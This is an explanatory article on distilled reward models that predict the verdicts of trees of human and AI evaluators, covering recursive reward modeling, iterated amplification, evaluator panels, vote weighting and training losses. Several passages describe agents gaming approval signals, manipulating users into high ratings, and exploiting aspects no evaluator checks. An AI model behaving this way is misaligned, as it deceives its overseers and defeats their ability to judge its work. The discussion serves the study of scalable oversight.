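# Training one reward model to predict the verdicts of a tree of human and AI evaluators

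## Why a tree of evaluators needs a cheaper substitute

A distilled reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how a group of human and AI evaluators, working together, would judge a piece of AI output. It is meant to supply the training signal for other AI systems on tasks where the output is too long or too technical for one person to judge, and where the full group is too slow and expensive to consult every time. Two research proposals developed the idea in 2018. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is now a routine method.

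### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward comes back, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In a board game the rules supply the number. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a sound piece of advice, and nobody can sit beside a system for weeks and grade each attempt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with both difficulties by learning the reward from a limited number of human judgements. For a language model the steps are these:

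1. The model in training, called the agent, writes two outputs in response to the same request.
2. A person reads both and marks the better one.
3. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any single output a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one output to the other.
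4. The agent writes many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the agent towards outputs with high scores. No person needs to read these.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement by having non-experts compare short stretches of behaviour. The agents learned these tasks with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and some new behaviours took about an hour of human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. The direct-alignment algorithms covered in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) train the agent directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but still need comparisons. Good comparisons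 are expensive and slow to collect at scale, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), even when one person can make each of them unaided.

A learned reward is attractive because the person only has to recognise a good result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described this as separating what the agent should achieve from how it should achieve it. Its stated assumption was that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where that holds, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves.

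### Outputs that one person cannot judge

Evaluating work can still be hard, even when it is easier than doing the work. A reader may spend a day on a long report and still be unable to check its statistics. Each file in a large program can look correct, yet the program may fail when two of its parts run together. Leike and colleagues listed several reasons why a person may be unable to judge a task without help: the material may be very technical, like raw machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network, or the effects may appear only long afterwards, as with a new gene released into an ecosystem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) called such tasks "beyond human scale".

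One alternative is to wait and see how things turn out, but this is slow. In one example, designing a public transit system, each new data point takes ten years to arrive. The other common alternative is to use a proxy that is quick to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but an agent trained hard on such a proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The 2018 proposals instead give the judge assistants. Suppose an agent has written a fantasy novel. Another AI model could summarise the plot, a second could check the grammar and a third could follow how the characters develop, and the person would use their notes to judge the book. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the person only needs to be able to break the task into clear smaller parts and do very small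 instances of it. For example, someone who cannot assess the security of a whole computer network may still be able to separate attacks on the servers from attacks on the routers, and to recognise a suspicious line in a log file.

Each part of an evaluation can be divided further. To compare two transit designs, a person might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question of usefulness can then be split into questions about the needs of particular groups of riders, capacity at bottlenecks and likely delays. An **evaluation tree** is a hierarchy of people and AI models in which the lower members do parts of an evaluation and the higher members combine them into one judgement. A **helper** is any member below the top, or root, that contributes a check, critique, summary or partial score. The tree's **verdict**, written *V*, is its final output on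 one piece of work or a pair of them. The verdict includes choices of value as well as findings of fact, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh low cost against reliability.

This only helps if a person with helpers judges better than a person alone. Christiano and colleagues thought this was likely, because human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives. They added that the collaboration need not be efficient, as long as it improves the result at all. They left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

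### The price of a verdict

Suppose a training run produces 2,000,000 outputs, and each verdict from the evaluation tree costs 15 dollars and takes ten minutes of human time. Judging every output would cost 30 million dollars and take about 333,000 hours, or about 167 years of full-time work for one person.

More staff would shorten the wait but not eliminate it, because an agent learns in rounds and the scores from one round have to arrive before the next begins. Suppose a run has 2,000 rounds of 1,000 outputs each, and 100 people work in parallel. Training would wait 100 minutes for verdicts in each round, or about 139 days in total, even if people worked around the clock.

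Developers can use the same remedy that RLHF already uses for a single judge. They run the tree on a sample of, say, 20,000 outputs, which costs 300,000 dollars and takes about 3,300 hours. They then train a model on the pairs of output and verdict, and use it to score the other 99% of the run. Training one model to reproduce the outputs of a more expensive model or procedure is called **distillation**, and the model trained here is a **distilled reward model**, written *r*.

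The 1% sample is an invented figure and may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues needed less than that in 2017, but their result is weak evidence for this case. A person can tell at a glance which of two Atari clips is better, and what shows at a glance is presumably easier for a model to learn. A verdict that depends on thirty separate checks may take many more examples. Leike and colleagues treated the amount of feedback needed as an open problem, and thought it depends on how well the reward model generalises to cases it has not seen.

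### Copying an answer and copying an approval

A tree of evaluators can produce work or grade it, and distillation can train a model to do either. Someone can ask the tree for the largest risks in a design, and a model trained on many such answers learns to write risk assessments itself. Someone can also give the tree a risk assessment written by another system and ask how good it is. The tree then returns a degree of approval, and a model trained on many of these ratings learns to grade. The model that copies answers is already an agent, while the one that copies approval is a reward model that an agent still has to train against.

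Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called the two versions imitative amplification and approval-based amplification. An imitative agent aims only to produce what the tree would have written, whereas an agent trained for approval can find ideas that no member of the tree would have had, as long as the tree can recognise them as good. It can also find ideas that merely sound convincing. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee good behaviour from the approval-based version, because the agent might game the approval signal.

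People disagree about how much the two versions differ. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that they are nearly equivalent given unlimited computation, since the imitated process could itself search all possible answers and return the one with the highest approval. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah replied that this was no longer imitation in the ordinary sense. Wei Dai also worried that if the evaluator in the approval version has any exploitable weakness, an agent trained for long enough will eventually find an answer that exploits it, and each update after that will make such answers more probable. William_S agreed, and thought that both versions had the problem. The disagreement seems to depend on how much the imitated process searches, because a tree that considers a handful of candidate answers has far fewer chances to find a weakness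 than one that considers millions.

In William_S's sketch, the assisted evaluator scores every sampled answer, and the update raises or lowers the answer's probability according to that score. This is the arrangement that costs 30 million dollars in the example above. If a distilled reward model scores the answers instead, the agent trains on predicted approval and can exploit errors in the prediction as well as weaknesses of the tree.

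### The proposals of 2018 and the precedent from Go

In **recursive reward modeling**, proposed by Leike and colleagues, people first train an agent *A*₁ by ordinary reward modeling on a task they can judge alone. At each later step *k*, the previous agent *A*ₖ₋₁ helps them evaluate the work of the next agent, *A*ₖ, and the reward model for *A*ₖ learns from this assisted feedback. The help might be a summary, background information or the solution to a sub-problem. The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent under evaluation, or the scheme gains nothing. People leave more of the detailed work to machines at each step, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of early helpers grow along the way. The reward models are distilled reward models in the sense used here, because they learn to predict judgements that a person and helpers make together.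 Leike and colleagues present the scheme as a research direction and write that its success is not guaranteed.

**Iterated amplification**, from Christiano and colleagues, trains a model *X* to answer questions. A person *H* splits a question into subquestions, passes these to copies of *X*, and composes the replies into an answer. This combined system is called Amplify^H(*X*). *X* then learns to predict the combined system's answer without going through the subquestions, and may reach it in a quite different way. At first *X* responds at random, so the person is in effect working alone and *X* learns only the simplest answers. Those answers make the combined system slightly better, *X* learns from the better system, and the cycle repeats. An additional model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and composes answers, so most of the training data requires no human time.

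The 2018 experiments used this answer-copying form on toy algorithmic tasks, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that for many important applications, researchers would instead learn a reward function from the combined system and train *X* to maximise it. Leike and colleagues described their proposal as an instance of iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation, so both lines of work include a distilled reward model.

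Both groups had a precedent in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a single neural network that takes a board position and returns two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and an estimate *v* of who will win. The network alone gives a quick first guess. Before each move a tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, in about 0.4 seconds, and arrives at improved move probabilities π. Training then pulls *p* towards π and *v* towards *z*, the actual winner of the game, by minimising

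*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²,

where the last term only keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The next search starts from better guesses and becomes stronger in its turn. Paul Christiano drew the parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay of 19 October 2017, a day after DeepMind (2017) announced the program: the network learns to bypass an expensive process, and the process improves as the network does. Ajeya Cotra's summary of his scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the two words of its title for the two halves of the loop. The search amplifies the network, and the network is a distillation of the search.

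The Go results also show how much a copy can lose. On the Elo scale of playing strength, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the finished program scored 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which scored 3,144. But much of the program's strength came from the search, and training had not moved that strength into the network. These numbers come from choosing moves in one game, so they are not a forecast for reward models.

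The parallel with Go fails in an important way, because the rules of Go determine who has won, so the value estimate can always be checked against the result of a game. Christiano and colleagues named the lack of such an external objective as the key difference between their method and its predecessors. In their method, the standard for a good answer is defined only by how a person divides questions and combines replies. A distilled reward model has the same problem, since it learns from verdicts and nothing in its training data shows whether a verdict was right.

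### Two sources of error

Let *q* be the true quality of an output, on the same scale as the verdict *V* and the score *r*. Then

*r* − *q* = (*r* − *V*) + (*V* − *q*).

The first term on the right, *r* − *V*, is the **distillation error**, the difference between the reward model's prediction and the tree's verdict. The second, *V* − *q*, is the **tree error**, the difference between the tree's verdict and the truth. The equation holds for any three numbers, but it is useful here because the two errors have different causes and remedies. Training on more verdicts or using a more capable reward model can reduce the distillation error, but only a better tree can reduce the tree error.

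The tree error and the distillation error can also have opposite signs. Suppose a report deserves a 4, the tree gives it a 7 and the model gives it a 6. The tree error is +3 and the distillation error is −1, so the model is closer to the truth than the tree is, by luck. If developers then train the model to match the tree's 7, its score becomes less accurate. When the verdicts are choices between two outputs, error is measured by how often verdicts disagree instead of by differences in score. If the tree picks the worse output in 15% of pairs and the model disagrees with the tree in 10%, the model is wrong in between 5% and 25% of pairs, depending on how many of the disagreements occur on pairs where the tree was wrong.

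Developers can measure the distillation error directly by comparing the model's scores with verdicts kept out of the training data, the standard kind of test that Leike and colleagues recommended for reward models. The tree error is much harder to measure because doing so requires *q*, and people build evaluation trees because they cannot readily see *q*. A reward model that agrees with its tree 95% of the time copies the tree well, but the tree's verdicts could still be poor.

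Suppose the tree for transit designs has no branch for the disruption that construction causes. Its verdicts then ignore disruption, and so does a reward model that copies them perfectly. The distillation error is zero, but all of the tree error remains. An agent trained against this model loses no reward by proposing to dig up the city centre for ten years, and gains some if that makes the finished design cheaper or faster. Leike and colleagues warned that if the evaluation leaves out one aspect of the task, the agent trained on it may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Another 20,000 verdicts from the same tree would not help, because they would all ignore disruption too.

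## How the tree reaches a verdict

A distilled reward model has to predict in one step what an evaluation tree works out in many. Leike and colleagues used a research paper as one of their examples. An agent has run a series of experiments and written them up, and a person has to score the paper from 0 to 10. With helpers, the evaluation might go like this:

1. **Split.** The person lists the questions on which the score depends. Did the agent run the experiments correctly? Does the text report the results accurately? Is the paper clear, is it new, and is it interesting?
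2. **Check.** Each question goes to a helper. If a question is still too large, the helper splits it again. To check the experiments, one model might rerun the code, another might examine the choice of statistical test, and a third might ask whether the sample was large enough.
3. **Combine.** The helpers send back scores and notes. The person reads them, decides how much each one matters, and gives a single number, *V*.

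In the fantasy-novel example, Leike and colleagues thought most educated people could do the helpers' jobs, which require far less writing than the novel. They also compared the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams.

The last step, combining the findings, affects the verdict as much as the checks do. Suppose the paper gets 9 for clarity, 9 for novelty, 8 for interest, 8 for accurate reporting and 1 for the experiments, because the agent tested its method on its training data. The average is 7, but a competent reviewer would reject the paper because its results are worthless. Two trees with identical helpers can therefore reach opposite verdicts, so a distilled reward model has to learn how its tree combines findings as well as what the helpers find.

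### Aspects that no helper checks

The transit tree that ignored construction work broke Leike and colleagues' requirement that every split be exhaustive. This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because splitting a task removes a safeguard that an ordinary reader provides without being asked. Someone who reads a whole novel may recognise that the ending comes from another book. Helpers assigned only to check the spelling or summarise the plot will not report it, so the agent can copy the ending without penalty.

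Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose the split and another criticise it by naming aspects it omits. The critic's job is easier because it only needs to find one gap, while the first agent has to think of everything. But the critic can only catch omissions it thinks of, and two copies of the same model will probably overlook many of the same things. They also suggested training the splitting agent on real-world results, so that it learns from outputs the tree approved that later failed. That would require a long wait for outcomes, which the tree was supposed to avoid.

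### Plans, objections and alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues used a comparison from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to explain why several layers of helpers might let a person evaluate harder tasks. Ordinary reward modeling resembles the statement ∃*x* φ(*x*), "there is an *x* such that φ(*x*) holds", because the agent supplies *x* and the person only checks whether φ(*x*) holds. For example, known algorithms can take exponentially long to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip only requires reading through its list of stops. Most computer scientists believe that many problems of this kind are much harder to solve than to check, and Leike and colleagues took this as support for their assumption that evaluation is easier than production.

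A layer of helpers adds a second quantifier, giving ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), or "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, φ(*x*, *y*) holds". Here *x* is a plan, *y* is an objection, and φ means "the plan survives the objection". No person could go through every possible objection, so one agent proposes a plan, a second looks for the most damaging objection it can find, and the person judges that one plan against that one objection. A third layer could add a reply to the objection. Nearly every formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", so Leike and colleagues concluded that recursive reward modeling might cover a very general space of tasks.

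The comparison shows how the person's share of the work can stay small while the questions become harder. But it assumes that the helper will find a fatal objection whenever one exists. If no objection succeeds, the plan may be strong or the critic may be weak. The comparison also assumes that the person judges φ correctly, whereas a real judge may dismiss a sound objection because it is tedious, or accept a bad one because it is well written. And the belief that solving is harder than checking is about the hardest cases of formal problems, so we can't use it to decide whether a novel or a policy proposal is easy to check.

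Leike and colleagues noted one exception. Checking a bare yes-or-no output, such as "this bridge is safe", may take as much work as answering the question from scratch. They thought that asking for an explanation as well would again make checking easier than answering, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

### Is a critique easier to judge than the work itself?

If a person cannot judge an output, perhaps they can judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. At the first level, a person answered the question. At the second, a person read two other people's worked answers, compared them and chose an answer. At the third, a person also read two critiques written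 at the second level. Two of the five subjects had a fourth level.

In a second set of experiments, Qwen2.5 AI models of two sizes wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged them. Most of the participants could not reliably answer the questions. The figures are the percentages of questions people got right.

| Questions, and who wrote the earlier answers and critiques | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | One level further |
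|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| College English, people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English for specialists, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Accuracy rose steadily when people judged other people's work, and they took about the same time per question or less. But someone at the third level also benefits from four earlier pieces of work, so Wen and colleagues compared the results with majority votes that used the same total effort. In school mathematics, judging critiques was still more accurate, at 90.6% against 86.6% for the best vote. In the other four subjects, its lead over the best vote was at most one question out of 64. Most of the improvement at that level could therefore have come from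 asking more people.

More encouragingly, people who judged AI critiques were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models that wrote them, even on questions where the people did badly alone. But at the next level, accuracy fell in all three settings in the table. Wen and colleagues also tried AI models as judges at every level. The models did poorly at the higher levels, though much stronger models have appeared since.

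Everyone in these experiments could also see the original question and gave their own answer to it. The experiments therefore measure how much it helps to read other people's work, which is only part of what the hypothesis claims. Also, no one had trained the critics to win arguments. The evidence supports adding a layer or two of critique, but gives little reason to expect that ten layers would be better.

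### Evaluation as a program of model calls

A tree that has to judge thousands of outputs needs a fixed procedure for combining its findings. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such procedure, a short program that calls a language model several times to decide which of two responses is better. In the branch step, the model reads the user's question and lists criteria for a good response, which might include relevance and clarity for a request to write about a trip to Hawaii. In the solve step, a separate call for each criterion scores both responses and explains the scores. The merge step either adds up the scores or passes them with the explanations to one more call that decides the winner. The program runs twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and declares a tie unless both runs pick the same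 winner.

Saha and colleagues compared the results with human preferences on MT-Bench, a collection of two-turn conversations. On writing questions, the open model LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed with people 43% of the time when asked directly which response was better, and 55% of the time with the program. Agreement was still 43% when the model listed the criteria and then scored them all in one call. It rose to 52% with a majority vote over several repeats of the whole evaluation, without any criteria. Repetition alone can thus account for about three quarters of the improvement, and judging each criterion separately may account for the rest.

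The program did more to reduce superficial biases. When the responses swapped places, the model changed its verdict in 52% of cases when asked directly and 17% with the program. When people preferred the shorter response, the model failed to choose it 55% of the time when asked directly and 39% with the program. GPT-4, a much stronger judge, gained less. Its agreement with people rose from 59% to 62%, and its sensitivity to order hardly changed.

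The branch step produces the list of criteria from the question, without using the responses. If one response contains an invented quotation, the list may have no criterion that covers it, because nothing in the question suggested that quotations would matter. The list is therefore exhaustive only for problems foreseeable from the question. Saha and colleagues left out trees with more than one level of branching because of the computation required, so their results provide little evidence about deep trees.

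More steps do not reliably produce a better judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges that use several steps, tools or models with three reasoning judges, which write out an evaluation and then give a verdict. On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs with subtle errors, the best multi-step judge, which can run code, scored 83.7%. The reasoning judges scored between 70% and 74%, and the other four multi-step judges between 50% and 67%. On another test, JudgeBench, the best reasoning judge scored 67.7% and the best multi-step judge 66.7%, while the other four multi-step judges scored 52% or less.

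The comparison is rough, since the judges use different underlying models and some scores come from their developers' own papers. The tests also use fixed pairs of responses, so a judge has little reason to look for outside evidence. But You and colleagues describe a weakness in the multi-step design. When each step works from the result of the one before, an early mistake limits every later step. For example, if the first helper extracts the wrong figures from a report, the later helpers will be checking the wrong figures, however careful they are.

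### Panels that discuss their disagreements

Several judges can each do the whole evaluation, instead of dividing it, and then compare their verdicts. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, a single judge receives all the first-round verdicts, verifies them, fills in gaps and writes a final evaluation. The other is a moderated discussion. The moderator reads only the transcript, never the problem or the proposed solution, so it cannot hint at an answer of its own. It chooses who speaks next, asks that judge to defend or concede a specific point, and brings back anyone who has been silent for two or more turns. A panel can also save effort by discussing only the cases where the judges disagree, as *JudgePanel* (2026) does.

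A judge who has found a real problem has a chance to convince the others in a discussion, but not in a vote. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined panels of three AI judges that checked factual claims and could answer that the evidence conflicts. In 27 cases from one dataset, the majority took a side even though the evidence conflicted. In 13 of these, two judges outvoted a third that had correctly reported the conflict. In the other 14, all three judges made the same mistake, so no method of counting votes could have helped.

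Discussion can also produce the wrong consensus. You et al. warn that ending the debate once the judges agree may suppress useful evidence from a minority. In the research paper example, the helper that discovers the agent tested on its training data has found a decisive flaw, and nobody should persuade it to compromise on a 6.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote also ignores differences in reliability. Suppose three checkers vote on whether an output is good. The first passes 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, the second passes 70% and 30%, and the third passes 60% and 40%. The first vote should count for more. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that weights votes by Bayes' rule. Let *Y* = 1 mean that the output is good, and let *s*ᵢ be the vote of checker *i*. Then

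Pr(*Y* = 1 | *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ) = Pr(*Y* = 1) × Pr(*s*₁ | *Y* = 1) × … × Pr(*s*ₘ | *Y* = 1) / Pr(*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ).

Dividing this by the same expression for *Y* = 0 cancels the denominator. The result is the odds that the output is good before anyone votes, multiplied by one ratio for each vote.

In this example, an output starts with even odds of being good, and three checkers vote yes, yes and no. The first yes is four times as likely for a good output as for a bad one (0.8/0.2 = 4), so it multiplies the odds by 4. The second yes multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The third checker rejects 40% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones, so its no multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The result is odds of 6.2 to 1, a probability of 0.86 that the output is good. If the first checker votes no and the other two vote yes, the odds are 0.25 × 2.33 × 1.5 = 0.875, a probability of 0.47, so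 the weighted rule narrowly rejects an output that a majority vote would pass.

To use the rule, developers need to know how accurate each checker is, which they would normally measure on a large set of outputs whose quality they already know. Weaver instead infers the accuracies mostly from how often the checkers agree, using a small labelled sample to estimate how common good outputs are. Suppose half of all outputs are good, so that each checker in the example passes half of everything. If their votes were unrelated, any two checkers would both pass an output 25% of the time. Instead, the first and second both pass it 31% of the time, the first and third 28%, and the second and third 27%, because all three tend to pass the good ones. If every checker does better than chance, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 80%, 70% and 60%. With more checkers, an exact fit is rarely possible,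 so Weaver searches for the accuracies that come closest.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A language model wrote 100 answers to each question, 33 open judges and reward models evaluated them, and Weaver picked the answer with the highest probability of being right. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% for an unweighted average of the scores of ten highly ranked reward models and 72.2% for taking the most common of the 100 answers. No method could have exceeded 91.9%, because the remaining questions had no correct answer among the 100.

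The formula suits checkers that all judge the same thing. When helpers divide an evaluation among themselves, each may judge something different. A good mark for a story's spelling is hardly evidence that its plot makes sense, and a single finding of fraud should be enough to reject a paper. Such a tree needs either a rule that treats some findings as decisive or a person who can recognize the decisive ones.

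### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the checkers err independently, meaning that once we know whether an output is good, knowing one checker's vote doesn't help predict another's. Suppose developers add an exact copy of the first checker to the example above as a fourth checker. Its yes vote multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 24.9 to 1, and raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.96, even though the copy adds no new information.

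Shared mistakes also distort the estimates of accuracy. Suppose the second and third checkers share a blind spot, so that they both pass an output 31% of the time instead of 27%. The calculation that gave accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% now gives 67%, 85% and 67%. The best checker now ties for last, because the method counts the agreement caused by the other two's shared errors as evidence that they are accurate.

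Real judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. To express how much *k* judges are worth, he used a formula from survey statistics:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄),

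where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges carried as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. However many similar judges one adds, the figure cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong.

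Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But he found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges chose between pairs of AI responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, 3.51 effective judges, for ten open models on a similar task. In that study, using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

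Kohli also tried several methods of weighting the votes, and they recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers. Weaver probably gained much more because its checkers differed in quality by up to 37.5 percentage points, so identifying the good ones helped a lot. Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from favoring the better ones. Even for Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional checker helped less, partly because the checkers shared biases on hard questions.

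When all the judges share a blind spot, adding votes helps little and new evidence helps more. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this to factual claims. If a panel agrees to accept a claim but the risk of a shared error is high, the system sends the claim to be checked against sources.

### What people add to AI judgements

Adding people is a natural way to get evaluators whose mistakes differ. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each carefully labelled by humans as accurate or inaccurate. Its AI rater was itself a small evaluation tree. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a rating. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common rating.

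The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online raters working without help were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked about as well as any on this same data, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

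They then tested nine kinds of AI help on separate groups of raters. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only search results with selected quotations, and no opinion from the AI, improved this significantly, to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and ratings were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much and did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. A debate format, with one AI argument for each side, avoided this problem but did not significantly improve accuracy.

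A tree's designers could apply this result when deciding what helpers send to the person at the root. A helper could return the relevant table and the lines of code that produced it, which would leave the person able to disagree, rather than reporting that "the statistics are sound" and inviting the person to take its word for it.

In another round, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who were shown search results and quotations. Combining these votes with the AI's ratings brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in the first round, but some raters had practised in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full reasoning,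 ratings and confidence made them less accurate.

A tree's accuracy can change as the people in it improve, even if its AI models and instructions stay the same. A reward model trained on the first round's verdicts would reproduce the judgement of less experienced raters. Help that was useful to raters when developers designed the tree may be harmful by the time they collect the next batch of verdicts.

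## Turning verdicts into a reward model

Once the tree has judged a sample of outputs, developers build the reward model by ordinary supervised learning. They adjust a model's parameters until its predictions match known answers, which here are the verdicts. If the 20,000 sampled outputs are transit designs, developers store each design with its request and verdict. They leave the helpers' notes out of the model's input because the notes won't exist for designs the tree never judges.

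The model is usually a language model with a new final layer in place of the one that predicts the next word. The new layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number, the score *r*.

Before training, the developers set some verdicts aside for testing, say 2,000 of the 20,000. They should set aside whole requests, with all the designs that answer them. Suppose the agent drew up ten designs for one city, and eight went into the training data. The model may predict the verdicts on the other two well because it has learned what the evaluators liked for that city, so the test would be weak evidence of how well it predicts verdicts for other cities.

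### Losses for scores, passes and comparisons

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the verdict. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Which loss to use depends on the form of the verdicts.

**Scores.** If the tree gives marks from 0 to 10, the usual loss is the squared error:

*L* = (*r* − *V*)².

If the tree gives a report 7 and the model gives it 5, the squared-error loss is 4. When similar outputs receive different verdicts, the score with the smallest average loss is the mean of those verdicts. SBERT's guide *Model Distillation* applies the method to web search, training a small model to match scores that three large models computed in advance for query-passage pairs. A variant fits the difference between two outputs' scores, *V*_A − *V*_B, instead of each score separately. If one person at the root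 marks everything a point higher than another would, the extra point cancels, as long as the same person judged both outputs.

**Pass or fail.** Here *V* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The logistic function σ(*r*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)) turns the model's score into a probability *p* of passing, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

*L* = −[*V* ln *p* + (1 − *V*) ln(1 − *p*)].

Confident mistakes produce large losses. For an output that passed, the loss is 0.11 if the reward model predicted a 90% chance of passing, 0.69 if it predicted 50% and 2.30 if it predicted 10%.

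**Comparisons.** Let *V* be 1 if the tree prefers output A and 0 if it prefers B. The Bradley–Terry model applies the logistic function to the gap between the two scores, *d* = *r*_A − *r*_B:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(*d*).

The loss is again the cross-entropy, with σ(*d*) in place of *p*. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the tree prefers A is 73%. If the tree does prefer A, the loss is 0.31, and a training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the prediction error of 27%. If the tree prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and the step lowers A's score and raises B's in proportion to the larger error of 73%.

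The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. If both outputs in a pair always answer the same request, the added amount can also differ between requests without changing the loss. The better of two terrible transit designs may then score higher than the better of two excellent ones. This does little harm when the training algorithm only compares outputs written for the same request, but it makes a fixed cutoff, such as approving every design that scores above 3, unreliable.

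Models trained with different losses also produce scores on different scales, which causes problems when a tree uses them as helpers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found this in Weaver, their weighted ensemble of 33 judges and reward models. After they rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1, the ensemble picked a right answer 79.0% of the time when they counted any score above 0.5 as a pass, and 87.5% of the time when they set the threshold using a small set of questions with known answers.

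### Why 70% is a better label than "A wins"

Suppose the tree compares designs A and B ten times and prefers A in seven of them. Developers could record the majority decision, *V* = 1, which is a hard label. They could also record the share, *V* = 0.7, which is a soft label and fits the same formula. With the soft label, the loss is smallest when σ(*d*) = 0.7, so the best gap is

*d* = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

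With the hard label there is no best gap, because a larger one always lowers the loss a little more.

| Score gap | Predicted chance of preferring A | Loss with hard label (*V* = 1) | Loss with soft label (*V* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.80 |

In practice training stops eventually, and the size of the gap then depends on how long training lasted and how easily the model can distinguish the two designs, not on how consistently the tree preferred A.

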